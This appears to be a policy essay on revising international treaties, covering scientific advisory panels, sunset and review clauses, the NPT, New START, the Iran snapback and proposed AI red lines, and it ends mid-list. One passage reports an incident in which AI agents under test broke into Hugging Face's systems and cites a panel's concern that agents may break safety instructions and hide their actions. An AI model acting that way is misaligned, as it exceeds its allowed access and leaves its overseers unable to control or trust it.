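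The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, about four months after its first meeting. The panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report did not need line-by-line approval from governments. It represents a broad consensus among the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point.

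The report bears on the objection that acting now would be premature. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. One example is the use of AI by terrorists or criminals to make biological weapons. The panel concluded that AI is lowering the expertise such people need, but that researchers still poorly understand how large the danger is and what conditions would bring it about. A government could cite this passage to support an early ban or to argue for waiting.

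The General Assembly limited the UN's scientific panel on AI to the "non-military domain", so the panel did not address autonomous weapons or chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. States negotiating a red line on autonomous weapons will therefore get no help from the panel.

The panel can also issue short briefs, and it released the first on 21 September 2026. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. In a press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the people running the test had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It considers another explanation more worrying: current training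 methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The brief appeared about two months after the incident became public, much sooner than a four-year assessment could have. Treaty drafters could borrow its definition of lost control, which the panel says occurs once people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. But no treaty uses that definition as a criterion, so the panel has nothing to judge against it.

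Like the ozone protocol's technology panel, the AI panel includes people from the industry it studies. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* identifies one member, Joëlle Barral, as an executive at Google DeepMind. She probably knows more about advanced models than most academics can learn from published papers, and her employer has a large stake in how governments regulate them. When asked at an event for the brief about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone, she criticised "investing in fear". Her position is reasonable, and Bengio also argued for a calmer discussion, but readers cannot tell how far an executive's view of the risks depends on her job. Disclosure lets readers take the connection into account but does not remove it.

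The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, predates the UN panel. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Independent experts write it with advice from people nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations. They published full reports in early 2025 and early 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, without recommending particular policies. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition in its report. The two projects share a leader and rely on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

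Neither body can trigger a decision. The UN panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it but do not have to vote. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. The AI Safety Report informs a series of international summits that produce voluntary statements. A trigger has only been proposed. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for states to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would only oblige governments to meet, and they would first have to agree on the thresholds.

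### Whether panels take the politics out of revision

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known argument that experts can change what governments want. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and policy aims. Governments turn to these experts when they face a problem they do not understand. The experts then define the problem, suggest solutions and sometimes take government jobs, so policies in different countries begin to converge. Haas had earlier found this pattern in Mediterranean pollution agreements, and he also applied the idea to the ban on CFCs.

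Karen Litfin disagreed in her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the science available in the 1980s did not point to a single policy, since people could use the same uncertain estimates to argue for waiting or for acting at once. Much depended on how "knowledge brokers", such as officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, selected and presented the findings. On her account, political actors had already shaped the experts' knowledge by the time it reached governments, so experts did not replace politics.

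The two accounts are closer than they look, since Haas included shared values and policy aims in his definition of the experts and never claimed they were neutral. This undermines any simple claim that panels depoliticise treaty revision. If experts are influential partly because they agree on what governments should do, a government that wants something else has good reason to contest who sits on the panel.

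Panels have helped most where governments already shared an aim and disagreed about a fact. By 1990 most parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted to stop using CFCs if they could afford to. Uncertainty about substitutes was holding them back, and the engineers' judgment resolved it. Governments shared no such aim in the disputes over whaling and emperor penguins, so scientific advice could not settle those disputes.

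Haas's argument may also depend partly on the cases he chose. CFC producers were developing substitutes as scientists became more certain of the danger, so it is hard to tell which changed governments' minds. Expert advice had much less effect in the case of methyl bromide, where the treaty and the type of panel were the same but many farmers did not think they had an adequate substitute.

Governments also start arguing earlier over a panel they expect to matter. Delegates in Geneva have spent days debating who may join a biological weapons panel that does not yet exist. The United States complained that the UN had chosen its AI experts in a "nontransparent way", and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI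 supercomputers. If the US government rejects the panel, the findings will have the least influence in the country where companies build many of the most advanced systems.

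## Sunset clauses and fixed terms

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. The expiry date can put pressure on governments to decide, though a scientific panel cannot make them do so. Opponents of the rule only have to wait for it to expire, so governments that want to keep it have to act before then.

Several other devices also involve deadlines or exits. They differ in what happens if the parties do nothing:

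| Device | How it works | If the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A rule has an end date | The rule ends |
| Fixed term with renewal | A whole treaty runs for a set number of years, and its text says how to extend it | The treaty ends, unless renewal is automatic |
| Review clause | The parties must reconsider a rule by a set date | The rule continues |
| Withdrawal right | A state may leave after giving notice | The rule continues for everyone |
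| Snapback | Earlier measures return automatically after a complaint | Nothing changes until someone complains, and then the earlier measures return |

The debate over sunset clauses predates all of these treaties. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law took effect would be dead by then. He argued that a legislature's power to repeal bad laws was not enough, because special interests can block a repeal that most people want. Madison answered that property rights would become uncertain as each deadline approached, and that supporters of the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones.

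The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made a more practical case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers who know little about a new problem can act at once, watch what happens, and decide again with better information. A mistaken rule does less harm if it expires. Governments may also accept a treaty limit more readily if they know when it will end.

### Five years for an unproven weapon

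In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague considered a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. A sub-committee voted for a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, then persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years, according to Holls's *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900). Crozier's official report, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), explained that nobody could aim accurately from a balloon, so the explosives might hit noncombatants without helping the attacker. But inventors might solve this problem, and a short term left governments free to reconsider.

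Crozier had the same worry as people who call a ban premature, but he added an end date instead of opposing the ban. This worked partly because armies had little use for balloons as weapons. A short term did not make governments willing to limit forces or weapons they already relied on. At the same conference, Russia proposed freezing the size of armies for five years, and the military experts, apart from Russia's own, concluded that even five years would be too difficult. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royce, 1928) describes how the great powers other than Russia also rejected a five-year freeze on new types of rifle.

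The balloon ban entered into force on 4 September 1900 and ended exactly five years later, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Governments did not meet again at The Hague until 1907, two years after the ban had lapsed. By then steerable airships existed and aeroplanes were developing quickly. Belgium proposed renewing the ban, and a committee supported the proposal by 30 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*. France, the leading air power, voted against, as did Russia.

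The 1907 version was to last until the end of a third peace conference. The First World War broke out before governments could hold one, and they never did. The ban is therefore formally still in force, according to a summary reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. It also stops applying once a state outside it joins a war, so it restrained nobody in either world war. Drafters who want a rule to expire should probably choose a calendar date and schedule the renewal meeting well before then, since the first version ended before governments had met again.

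Governments let the ban lapse just as aircraft were becoming dangerous, and critics of sunset clauses can fairly point to this. But a permanent ban would probably not have held either, since any state could have left with a year's notice and the leading air powers wanted their airships. The delegates of 1907 more usefully extended a separate rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by any means whatsoever". That rule had no end date and did not depend on how accurate bombing from balloons was.

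### What governments received for making the NPT permanent

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years because countries such as West Germany and Italy, which had the industry to build nuclear weapons, did not want to give up the option forever under an untested treaty. Article X(2) required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, at which a majority of all the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The article had no rule for what would happen if neither option won a majority.

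The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, and 175 of the 178 parties attended, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). Permanent extension needed 90 votes. More than 100 governments had signed a Canadian proposal for it, so its supporters could have won a vote, but they preferred to avoid one because dozens of states might have formally opposed making the treaty permanent. Indonesia and several other countries wanted rolling terms of 25 years instead, which would have given them regular opportunities to demand more from the nuclear-weapon states.

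Governments that were unhappy with the pace of disarmament used the deadline to obtain three things:

- **A stronger review process**, with preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference.
- **A list of principles and objectives**, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and continued cuts in arsenals.
- **A resolution on the Middle East**, calling for a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arab states, led by Egypt, had made clear that their position on extension depended on this issue. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a weaker version of a draft from 14 Arab states.

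On 11 May 1995, the NPT Review and Extension Conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because a majority of the parties supported doing so. The Arms Control Association says in *The NPT in 1995* that this would have been impossible without addressing the Middle East. According to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, people came to call the bargain "permanence with accountability".

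The Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date helped non-nuclear states win promises that the nuclear-weapon states would probably not have made otherwise. But the exchange was uneven, because the extension was permanent and legally binding while the promises were political. States adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and a dispute over the zone later kept a review conference from reaching agreement. Non-nuclear states can complain about unkept promises, but they can no longer refuse to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

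Rolling terms would have preserved that power, but at some risk. A second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, when the pandemic forced the parties to postpone their review conference by two years. They might have extended the treaty by post or for a short period, but the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons would have depended on their doing so.

### How New START ended without a decision

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, ended because the two governments did not agree on a replacement. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026).

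The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed on it in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The deadline forced them to decide, but they did not update the text, which still did not cover China or several new kinds of Russian weapon.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. President Donald Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to take part because it had an estimated 600 warheads, compared with around 4,000 each for Russia and the United States. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

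When a reporter asked about New START's approaching expiry date, Trump replied, "If it expires, it expires." He could have withdrawn from the treaty earlier by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events had made withdrawal necessary, but letting it expire required no notice or explanation.

There is a reasonable case for letting an outdated treaty expire. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that arms control in this century is impossible without China because its stockpile is growing so quickly (Salon, *We're at risk of an arms race*, 2026), and Russia had already stopped allowing inspections under New START. But New START's expiry did not produce the better agreement that Trump had promised. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while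 they talked. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject.

The side that gains most from a treaty's expiry can bargain hardest, because the other side has to offer something to keep the rule. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of wanting to be free to expand its forces. But Russia can add warheads too, and experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years. A deadline gives two governments no reason to compromise if both expect to benefit from the end of a limit or care little about keeping it.

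### What legislatures do with their own deadlines

Few arms treaties have had to be renewed, so they provide little evidence of whether a deadline makes governments reconsider a rule properly. Legislatures have more experience with such deadlines. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws that would close government agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney, a scholar of public administration, found in a 1990 survey that 12 of the 36 had since repealed or suspended these laws. The reviews took a great deal of time and money, and legislators seldom closed an important agency.

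Texas kept its sunset reviews and has taken them seriously. A commission with its own staff studies each agency, usually every 12 years, and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies since the late 1970s and merged many others. But in 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill that would have kept several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on unrelated bills he wanted. The agencies survived, but most of the people their closure would have hurt had no stake in the dispute.

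Congress put an end date of December 2005 on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which it had passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. After hearings, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006, with some new safeguards, and extended the other two. Legislators may have concluded that the powers were useful, so the high renewal rate does not prove that the review was a formality. Those two powers lapsed in March 2020 even though both chambers wanted to keep them. The House voted for renewal by 278 to 136 and the Senate by 80 to 16, but they passed different versions and never reconciled them.

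Deadlines seem to produce real reviews when somebody has the staff and the duty to carry them out. Among treaty bodies, the Montreal Protocol's panels come closest to having both. Accidental lapse is also a greater danger for treaties than for national laws. Two legislative chambers can fail to renew a rule even when large majorities favour it, and almost 200 governments that decide by consensus can fail much more easily.

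### Waiting out the Iran deal

Iran and six other countries agreed in 2015 to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The restrictions were to expire in stages. The UN embargo on arms sales was to last five years, and restrictions on missile technology were to last eight. The main cap on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile size were to last 15. Inspectors would monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25.

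Critics said that Iran could spend those years preparing for the end of the limits. A government that needs three years to build an enrichment plant, for example, can start building in year 12 of a 15-year ban on running one. President Barack Obama conceded in April 2015 that from about the thirteenth year Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. Supporters replied that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, and that the NPT would still forbid it to build a weapon after they ended. Keeping inspectors in place for longer than the limits was sensible, because they would probably have seen preparations under way. Neither view was tested, because the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

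The deal also included a snapback, which the UN Security Council wrote into resolution 2231. The UN's account of a Council meeting in March 2026 explains how it worked:

1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day period began.
3. Unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief within that period, the earlier UN sanctions returned automatically.

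Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions. Under the snapback, they could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. A single participant could restore all the earlier sanctions, provided at least one permanent member agreed.

However, the snapback was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, so a complaint made on or after 19 September would have come too late. France, Germany and Britain started the process in August, and the Council then failed to adopt resolutions that would have continued the relief. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the deadline. Without that deadline, the three governments could have kept the option of restoring sanctions while they negotiated.

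Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. According to Guinée360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026), Russia argues that nobody validly triggered the snapback, so the resolution expired on schedule. France, Britain and the United States reply that the sanctions were back before the expiry date, so that date no longer matters. *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*, in Tehran Times, reports that Iran also argues that the three European countries had broken their own promises under the deal and had lost the right to complain. At the September 2026 meeting it describes, the Chinese envoy said of the deal, officially abbreviated as JCPOA, "we are witnessing the sunset of the JCPOA".

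The European case looks stronger on the text, since the procedure requires only a notification from a participant and does not mention whether that participant has itself complied. The objection still has some basis in general international law, under which a state that breaks an agreement may lose the right to rely on it. No court has ruled on the question.

The automatic return also restored only the sanctions, and enforcing them takes further decisions that Russia and China can obstruct. In March 2026 the United States complained that they were blocking the appointment of a chair for the Council's sanctions committee. On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who would monitor the sanctions, according to Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). Russia had also used its veto in 2024 to end the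 panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. It could do so because the panel's mandate had an end date, while the sanctions had none and stayed in place.

### The Antarctic mining ban after 2048

People often say that the ban on mining in Antarctica expires in 2048, but it has no expiry date. The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It entered into force in January 1998. Until 2048, changing the ban takes the agreement of every consultative party, meaning the countries with a say in decisions about Antarctica. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, and Article 25 makes it very hard for that conference to allow mining:

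1. A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
2. Three quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including every one of the original 26.
3. The ban stays in place until there is a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and under what conditions.

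The 50-year date was a compromise. Governments had negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to join it and pressed for a ban. The United States did not want a ban that later generations could never lift. The right to call a conference after 50 years, together with a way to withdraw, helped persuade it to agree. Drafters can therefore get some of the diplomatic benefit of a sunset clause without letting the rule lapse.

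The withdrawal clause is the weakest part of the arrangement. If a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. Any one of the original 26 countries could block the change by refusing to ratify it, but could not then stop the others from leaving.

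A review date may also encourage some of the same preparation as an expiry date. In 2024 witnesses told a British parliamentary committee that Russian ships surveying the Antarctic seabed might be looking for oil and gas, which Russia denied. A company that invests in such surveys takes a much bigger risk than one waiting for a ban to expire, because drilling will still be illegal if governments do nothing in 2048.

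## Whether flexible commitments are weaker commitments

Critics of the Iran deal worried that Iran would spend the years of restrictions preparing for their end. The same worry applies to any rule that governments expect to change, and scholars disagree about whether revisable rules are generally weaker for this reason.

### How the prospect of revision could weaken a rule

The argument that it does has four steps:

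1. Governments know that they may later be able to change the rule or leave it.
2. They therefore spend less on complying. A government that expects a weapons ban to lapse may mothball a factory instead of demolishing it.
3. People who lose from the rule, such as manufacturers of the banned product, organise to have it loosened.
4. The rule then restrains states less, even before anyone has changed a word of it.

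The second step is plausible. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, points out that even states that want to cooperate have less reason to invest in complying if they fear their partners will soon quit. But the effect depends on which way people expect the rule to move. The prospect of a looser rule discourages investment, while chemical companies that expected stricter limits on CFCs had a reason to develop substitutes sooner.

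Most theories of trade agreements take the political pressure on governments as given. Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* instead models lobbying that responds to the agreement's design, and argues that the usual approach misses important points about escape clauses. If that is right, drafters who add an escape clause cannot assume that demand for it will stay the same. But industries also lobby against permanent rules, and a government that cannot loosen a rule may break it or leave the treaty, as Iceland left the whaling convention.

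The conclusion also depends on comparing a flexible treaty with a permanent rule that has the same content and members. Defenders of flexible treaties doubt that states would have agreed to such a rule.

### Why states may promise more if they can correct mistakes

Helfer accepts that easy exit makes a treaty less reliable once it is in force. But he argues that it also makes states more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments, because they can leave easily if the treaty turns out badly. He therefore disagrees with the legal scholar John Setear, who concluded from a study of the ozone treaties that banning withdrawal altogether is presumably best. A ban helps if every state has already joined, but it may deter some from joining.

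In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) makes a related argument about time limits. She considers states that would all gain from an agreement but do not know how it will divide the gains. Each state risks being stuck with a bad share if the terms are permanent, whereas an agreement that runs for a few years lets the states renegotiate using what they have learned. The greater the uncertainty, the more likely they are to want a limited term.

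Cooperation under the International Coffee Agreements lasted for decades, although each agreement was temporary. The 1962 agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a fixed term. The governments altered the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one.

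A trial period is less useful if states cannot tell what caused the results. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* calls this problem noise. A coffee exporter's income might fall because of its quota or because of a frost, and the harder it is to separate the two, the less a government learns by waiting. Bans create a further problem because a successful ban stops the activity that would have shown whether the danger was real. States then have to learn from laboratory work, accidents, or countries outside the ban, whereas coffee exporters kept trading under their agreement and could see how it affected them.

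### The price of an escape

An escape clause lets a state suspend a duty temporarily without leaving the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In some years, an unexpected shock puts one government under intense pressure to protect a domestic industry. With an escape clause, it can raise a barrier for that period, accept a penalty, and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may need the same clause later.

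The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose that breaking the rule is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 20 in a crisis, and that the future benefits of the agreement are worth 15:

- If the penalty is 1, the government uses the clause every year, and the rule means almost nothing.
- If the penalty is 8, it complies in ordinary years. In a crisis it gains 20, pays 8 and keeps the agreement.
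- If the penalty is 30, it will not use the clause. In a crisis it does better by breaking the agreement outright, gaining 20 and losing 15.

In this example, any penalty between 2 and 15 gives the government a reason to comply in normal times and to return after a crisis. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a clause with a moderate penalty makes trade agreements deeper, more durable and easier to reach.

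By this standard, many of the opt-outs in older treaties carried too small a penalty. A state that objects to a ship safety rule at least risks having its certificates rejected in foreign ports, but Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium carries no penalty under the whaling convention and has no end date.

Helfer's distinction between benefits limited to members and benefits that also reach outsiders helps explain when exit is dangerous. A country that leaves a free trade agreement loses its access to the other members' markets, so drafters can offer an easy exit without much risk that anyone will use it. A country that leaves a treaty protecting the atmosphere still enjoys the cleaner air that the others pay for. Most weapons bans are similar, because a state that leaves still benefits while its rivals remain disarmed. Drafters can give states a reason to stay by adding benefits that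 only members receive, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade rules.

### One ban in three versions

The two arguments can support different designs, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose states adopt 100 bans on new technologies before they know whether the danger is real. After ten years, it is clear that 20 were mistaken and 80 were justified.

If the bans are permanent, all 100 stay in force, including the 20 mistaken ones. With a sunset clause, nobody renews the mistaken bans, so they lapse. But if renewal of a justified ban fails 30% of the time because of a veto or a missed deadline, 24 of the 80 justified bans lapse too. With a review clause, if states repeal 40% of the mistaken bans and wrongly repeal 5% of the justified ones, 12 mistaken bans stay in force and 4 justified ones are lost.

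| Design | Mistaken bans still in force | Justified bans lost | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sunset clause | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Review clause | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The review clause produces the fewest errors, but the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. Let keeping a mistaken ban cost 1 and losing a justified ban cost *L*. The total costs are then:

- *permanent: 20*
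- *sunset: 24L*
- *review: 12 + 4L*

The sunset clause does the least harm if *L* is below 0.6, the review clause if *L* is between 0.6 and 2, and the permanent ban if *L* is above 2. If *L* is 10, meaning that losing a justified ban is ten times as bad as keeping a mistaken one, the harm is 20 for the permanent ban, 52 for the review clause and 240 for the sunset clause. At that ratio, even a 5% chance of wrongful repeal outweighs the benefit of being able to correct mistakes.

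But this assumes that states would adopt all 100 bans in any of the three versions. Suppose instead that states would reject 50 of the bans, 10 mistaken and 40 justified, if they had to be permanent. The loss under the permanent design is now 10 + 40*L*. With *L* at 10, that is 410, far more than under either alternative. Insisting on permanence is therefore a good strategy only if few states would refuse to sign.

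The probabilities are invented, and the calculation excludes any harm from weak compliance during the first ten years. The sunset clause looks even worse if governments comply half-heartedly because they expect the ban to end.

### What treaties usually contain

Koremenos also assembled a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, all registered with the United Nations and concluded between 1925 and 2004. One group of coders judged the problems each agreement's drafters faced, and another recorded its provisions. This prevented a coder who had seen a time limit from assuming that the drafters must have been uncertain.

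The shares below come from the 2019 article and from two chapters of her 2016 book, *(Re)discovering the continent* and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*:

| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| High uncertainty about the agreement's consequences | 60% |
| Fixed term, all agreements | More than half |
| Fixed term, economic agreements | Over 80% |
| Fixed term, environmental agreements | Just over half |
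| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No fixed term, withdrawal clause or escape clause | About 6% (13 agreements) |

Almost every treaty in the sample has some way out. Agreements that faced high uncertainty were also more likely to have a fixed term, as Koremenos had predicted. Rosendorff and Milner made a side prediction that sunset clauses and planned renegotiations would be less common than escape clauses because they are more burdensome. Fixed terms are much more common than escape clauses in this sample, but Rosendorff and Milner were writing about trade, where escape clauses are standard.

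Koremenos also warns against judging how serious a commitment was by how long the treaty lasted, in response to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had treated longer-lasting agreements as more durable commitments. Many short agreements end on schedule because they have done their job or the parties have replaced them, and a permanent treaty may last because it requires little of its parties. She suggests that the coffee agreements arguably required states to change their behaviour more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. The comparison is rough, since exporters profited from the coffee quotas, but it does show that a treaty can last longer without requiring more of its parties.

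States seldom use their right to leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. The rate stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over those decades. However, these counts don't capture the effect of threats to withdraw. Helfer describes how the United States used threats and actual withdrawals to pressure the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and rejoined after they changed their behaviour.

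Leaving a treaty can also harm a state in ways the treaty does not mention. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt uses data on all treaties registered with the United Nations to argue that after a state withdraws, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Their reactions vary a lot, so a government cannot know in advance how much it will lose. A powerful state may also care less about losing future agreements than its partners do.

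### Why the numbers cannot settle the argument

Koremenos's figures describe what states put in treaties. They do not show whether a time limit or an escape clause makes states comply more or less. Comparing compliance under flexible and rigid treaties would not show this either, because states choose the design to fit the problem. If drafters use fixed terms mainly for risky agreements, those agreements may fail more often even if the fixed terms help. If they use permanent terms mainly for vague promises, compliance with permanent treaties will be high because states have so little to do. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway.

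The sample also contains only agreements that states concluded. It omits negotiations that collapsed because one side insisted on permanence or on a sunset clause, since these never entered the UN's register. This problem, which Koremenos discusses in an appendix to her book, affects both arguments because the treaties that would provide the best comparison do not exist.

Earlier dealings between the same states complicate the comparison further. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that theories of treaty design overlook existing agreements between prospective partners. Two governments that have cooperated successfully for decades may need fewer formal safeguards, so their treaty could be less flexible and better observed without one causing the other.

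Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), studied anti-dumping laws, which let a country raise tariffs on imports it considers unfairly cheap. Countries with such laws can make much better use of the flexibility in world trade rules than countries without them. After correcting statistically for the fact that countries choose whether to pass these laws, Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with them were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is fairly direct evidence that flexibility can deepen a commitment. But the correction depends on assumptions about why countries pass the laws, and the finding may not apply to weapons bans, whose parties usually cannot retaliate against one another as trade partners can.

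Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, tested the learning argument on treaties that protect foreign investors. They argue that governments renegotiate after learning more about the legal and political consequences of their commitments, particularly through arbitration. The finding supports Koremenos but is also compatible with the pessimistic argument, because a government that has just faced an expensive claim from an investor has learned what the treaty means and has also gained a reason to loosen it.

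There is less evidence on environmental treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that researchers know little about how withdrawal clauses affect states' decisions to take part. It is even harder to establish whether an easy amendment rule makes states less likely to obey a prohibition, because there are few prohibitions to compare and they differ in many other ways.

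### Consent and rule by majority

Flexibility raises a legal objection as well as a practical one. Treaties traditionally rest on consent, but an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol also binds the states that voted against it. The parliament of such a state may have approved the original treaty but never seen the new rule, and the country's voters cannot vote out the foreign governments that adopted it.

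In 2006, a US federal appeals court raised a version of this objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had argued that US regulators allowed more methyl bromide than a decision by the protocol's parties permitted. The court ruled that the parties' decision was not law that American courts could enforce, and warned that letting an international body make such law would raise serious constitutional problems. The case concerned a decision on exemptions rather than an adjustment, but the court's worry about delegating lawmaking applies to both.

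The usual reply is that the state consented to the voting procedure when it joined. The same is true in companies and clubs, where a member who loses a vote cannot claim never to have agreed to majority rule. The right to withdraw strengthens the reply, because a state that strongly objects can leave.

In *COPing with Consent* (2002), the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée argues that formal consent explains only part of law's influence. States are also more likely to treat a rule as law if they share an understanding of it and regard the process that produced it as legitimate. Brunnée studies conferences of the parties to environmental treaties, which adopt many detailed rules by decision, without ratification. These rules can shape what states do even if their legal status is unclear. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences,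 but the parties adopted their procedure by decision. Under it, a country that exceeded its emission limit would lose 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for each tonne of excess.

That is a good explanation of why states follow rules they never ratified. It is less helpful to a government that took part in a fair process, lost the argument and still objects.

Andrew Guzman, another legal scholar, attacks the consent requirement itself in *Against Consent* (2012). If every state must agree to a change, any state that benefits from the present rules can block it, however much those rules harm others. He therefore wants international law to rely less on consent. The review conferences on nuclear and conventional weapons support his complaint, but states that expect to be outvoted may refuse to join a treaty.

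The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this difficulty because a majority cannot use adjustments to add chemicals to the list. A government that joined could therefore foresee roughly what others might impose on it. The claim that a state had consented in advance would be much weaker if the majority could ban any technology it came to consider dangerous.

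## Which parts of an AI red line go out of date

No treaty yet bans an AI behaviour, but campaigners have published proposals specific enough to examine part by part. Some parts would need changing much sooner than others.

### What campaigners and governments have proposed

Two non-profit organisations, CeSIA and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the United Nations in September 2025. They give examples of possible prohibitions without endorsing any, and say that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the wording. Some examples would restrict what people do with AI. People could not:

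- let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons;
- use weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring;
- deploy a system that deceives people into thinking it is human.

Other examples depend on what a system can do. Developers could not:

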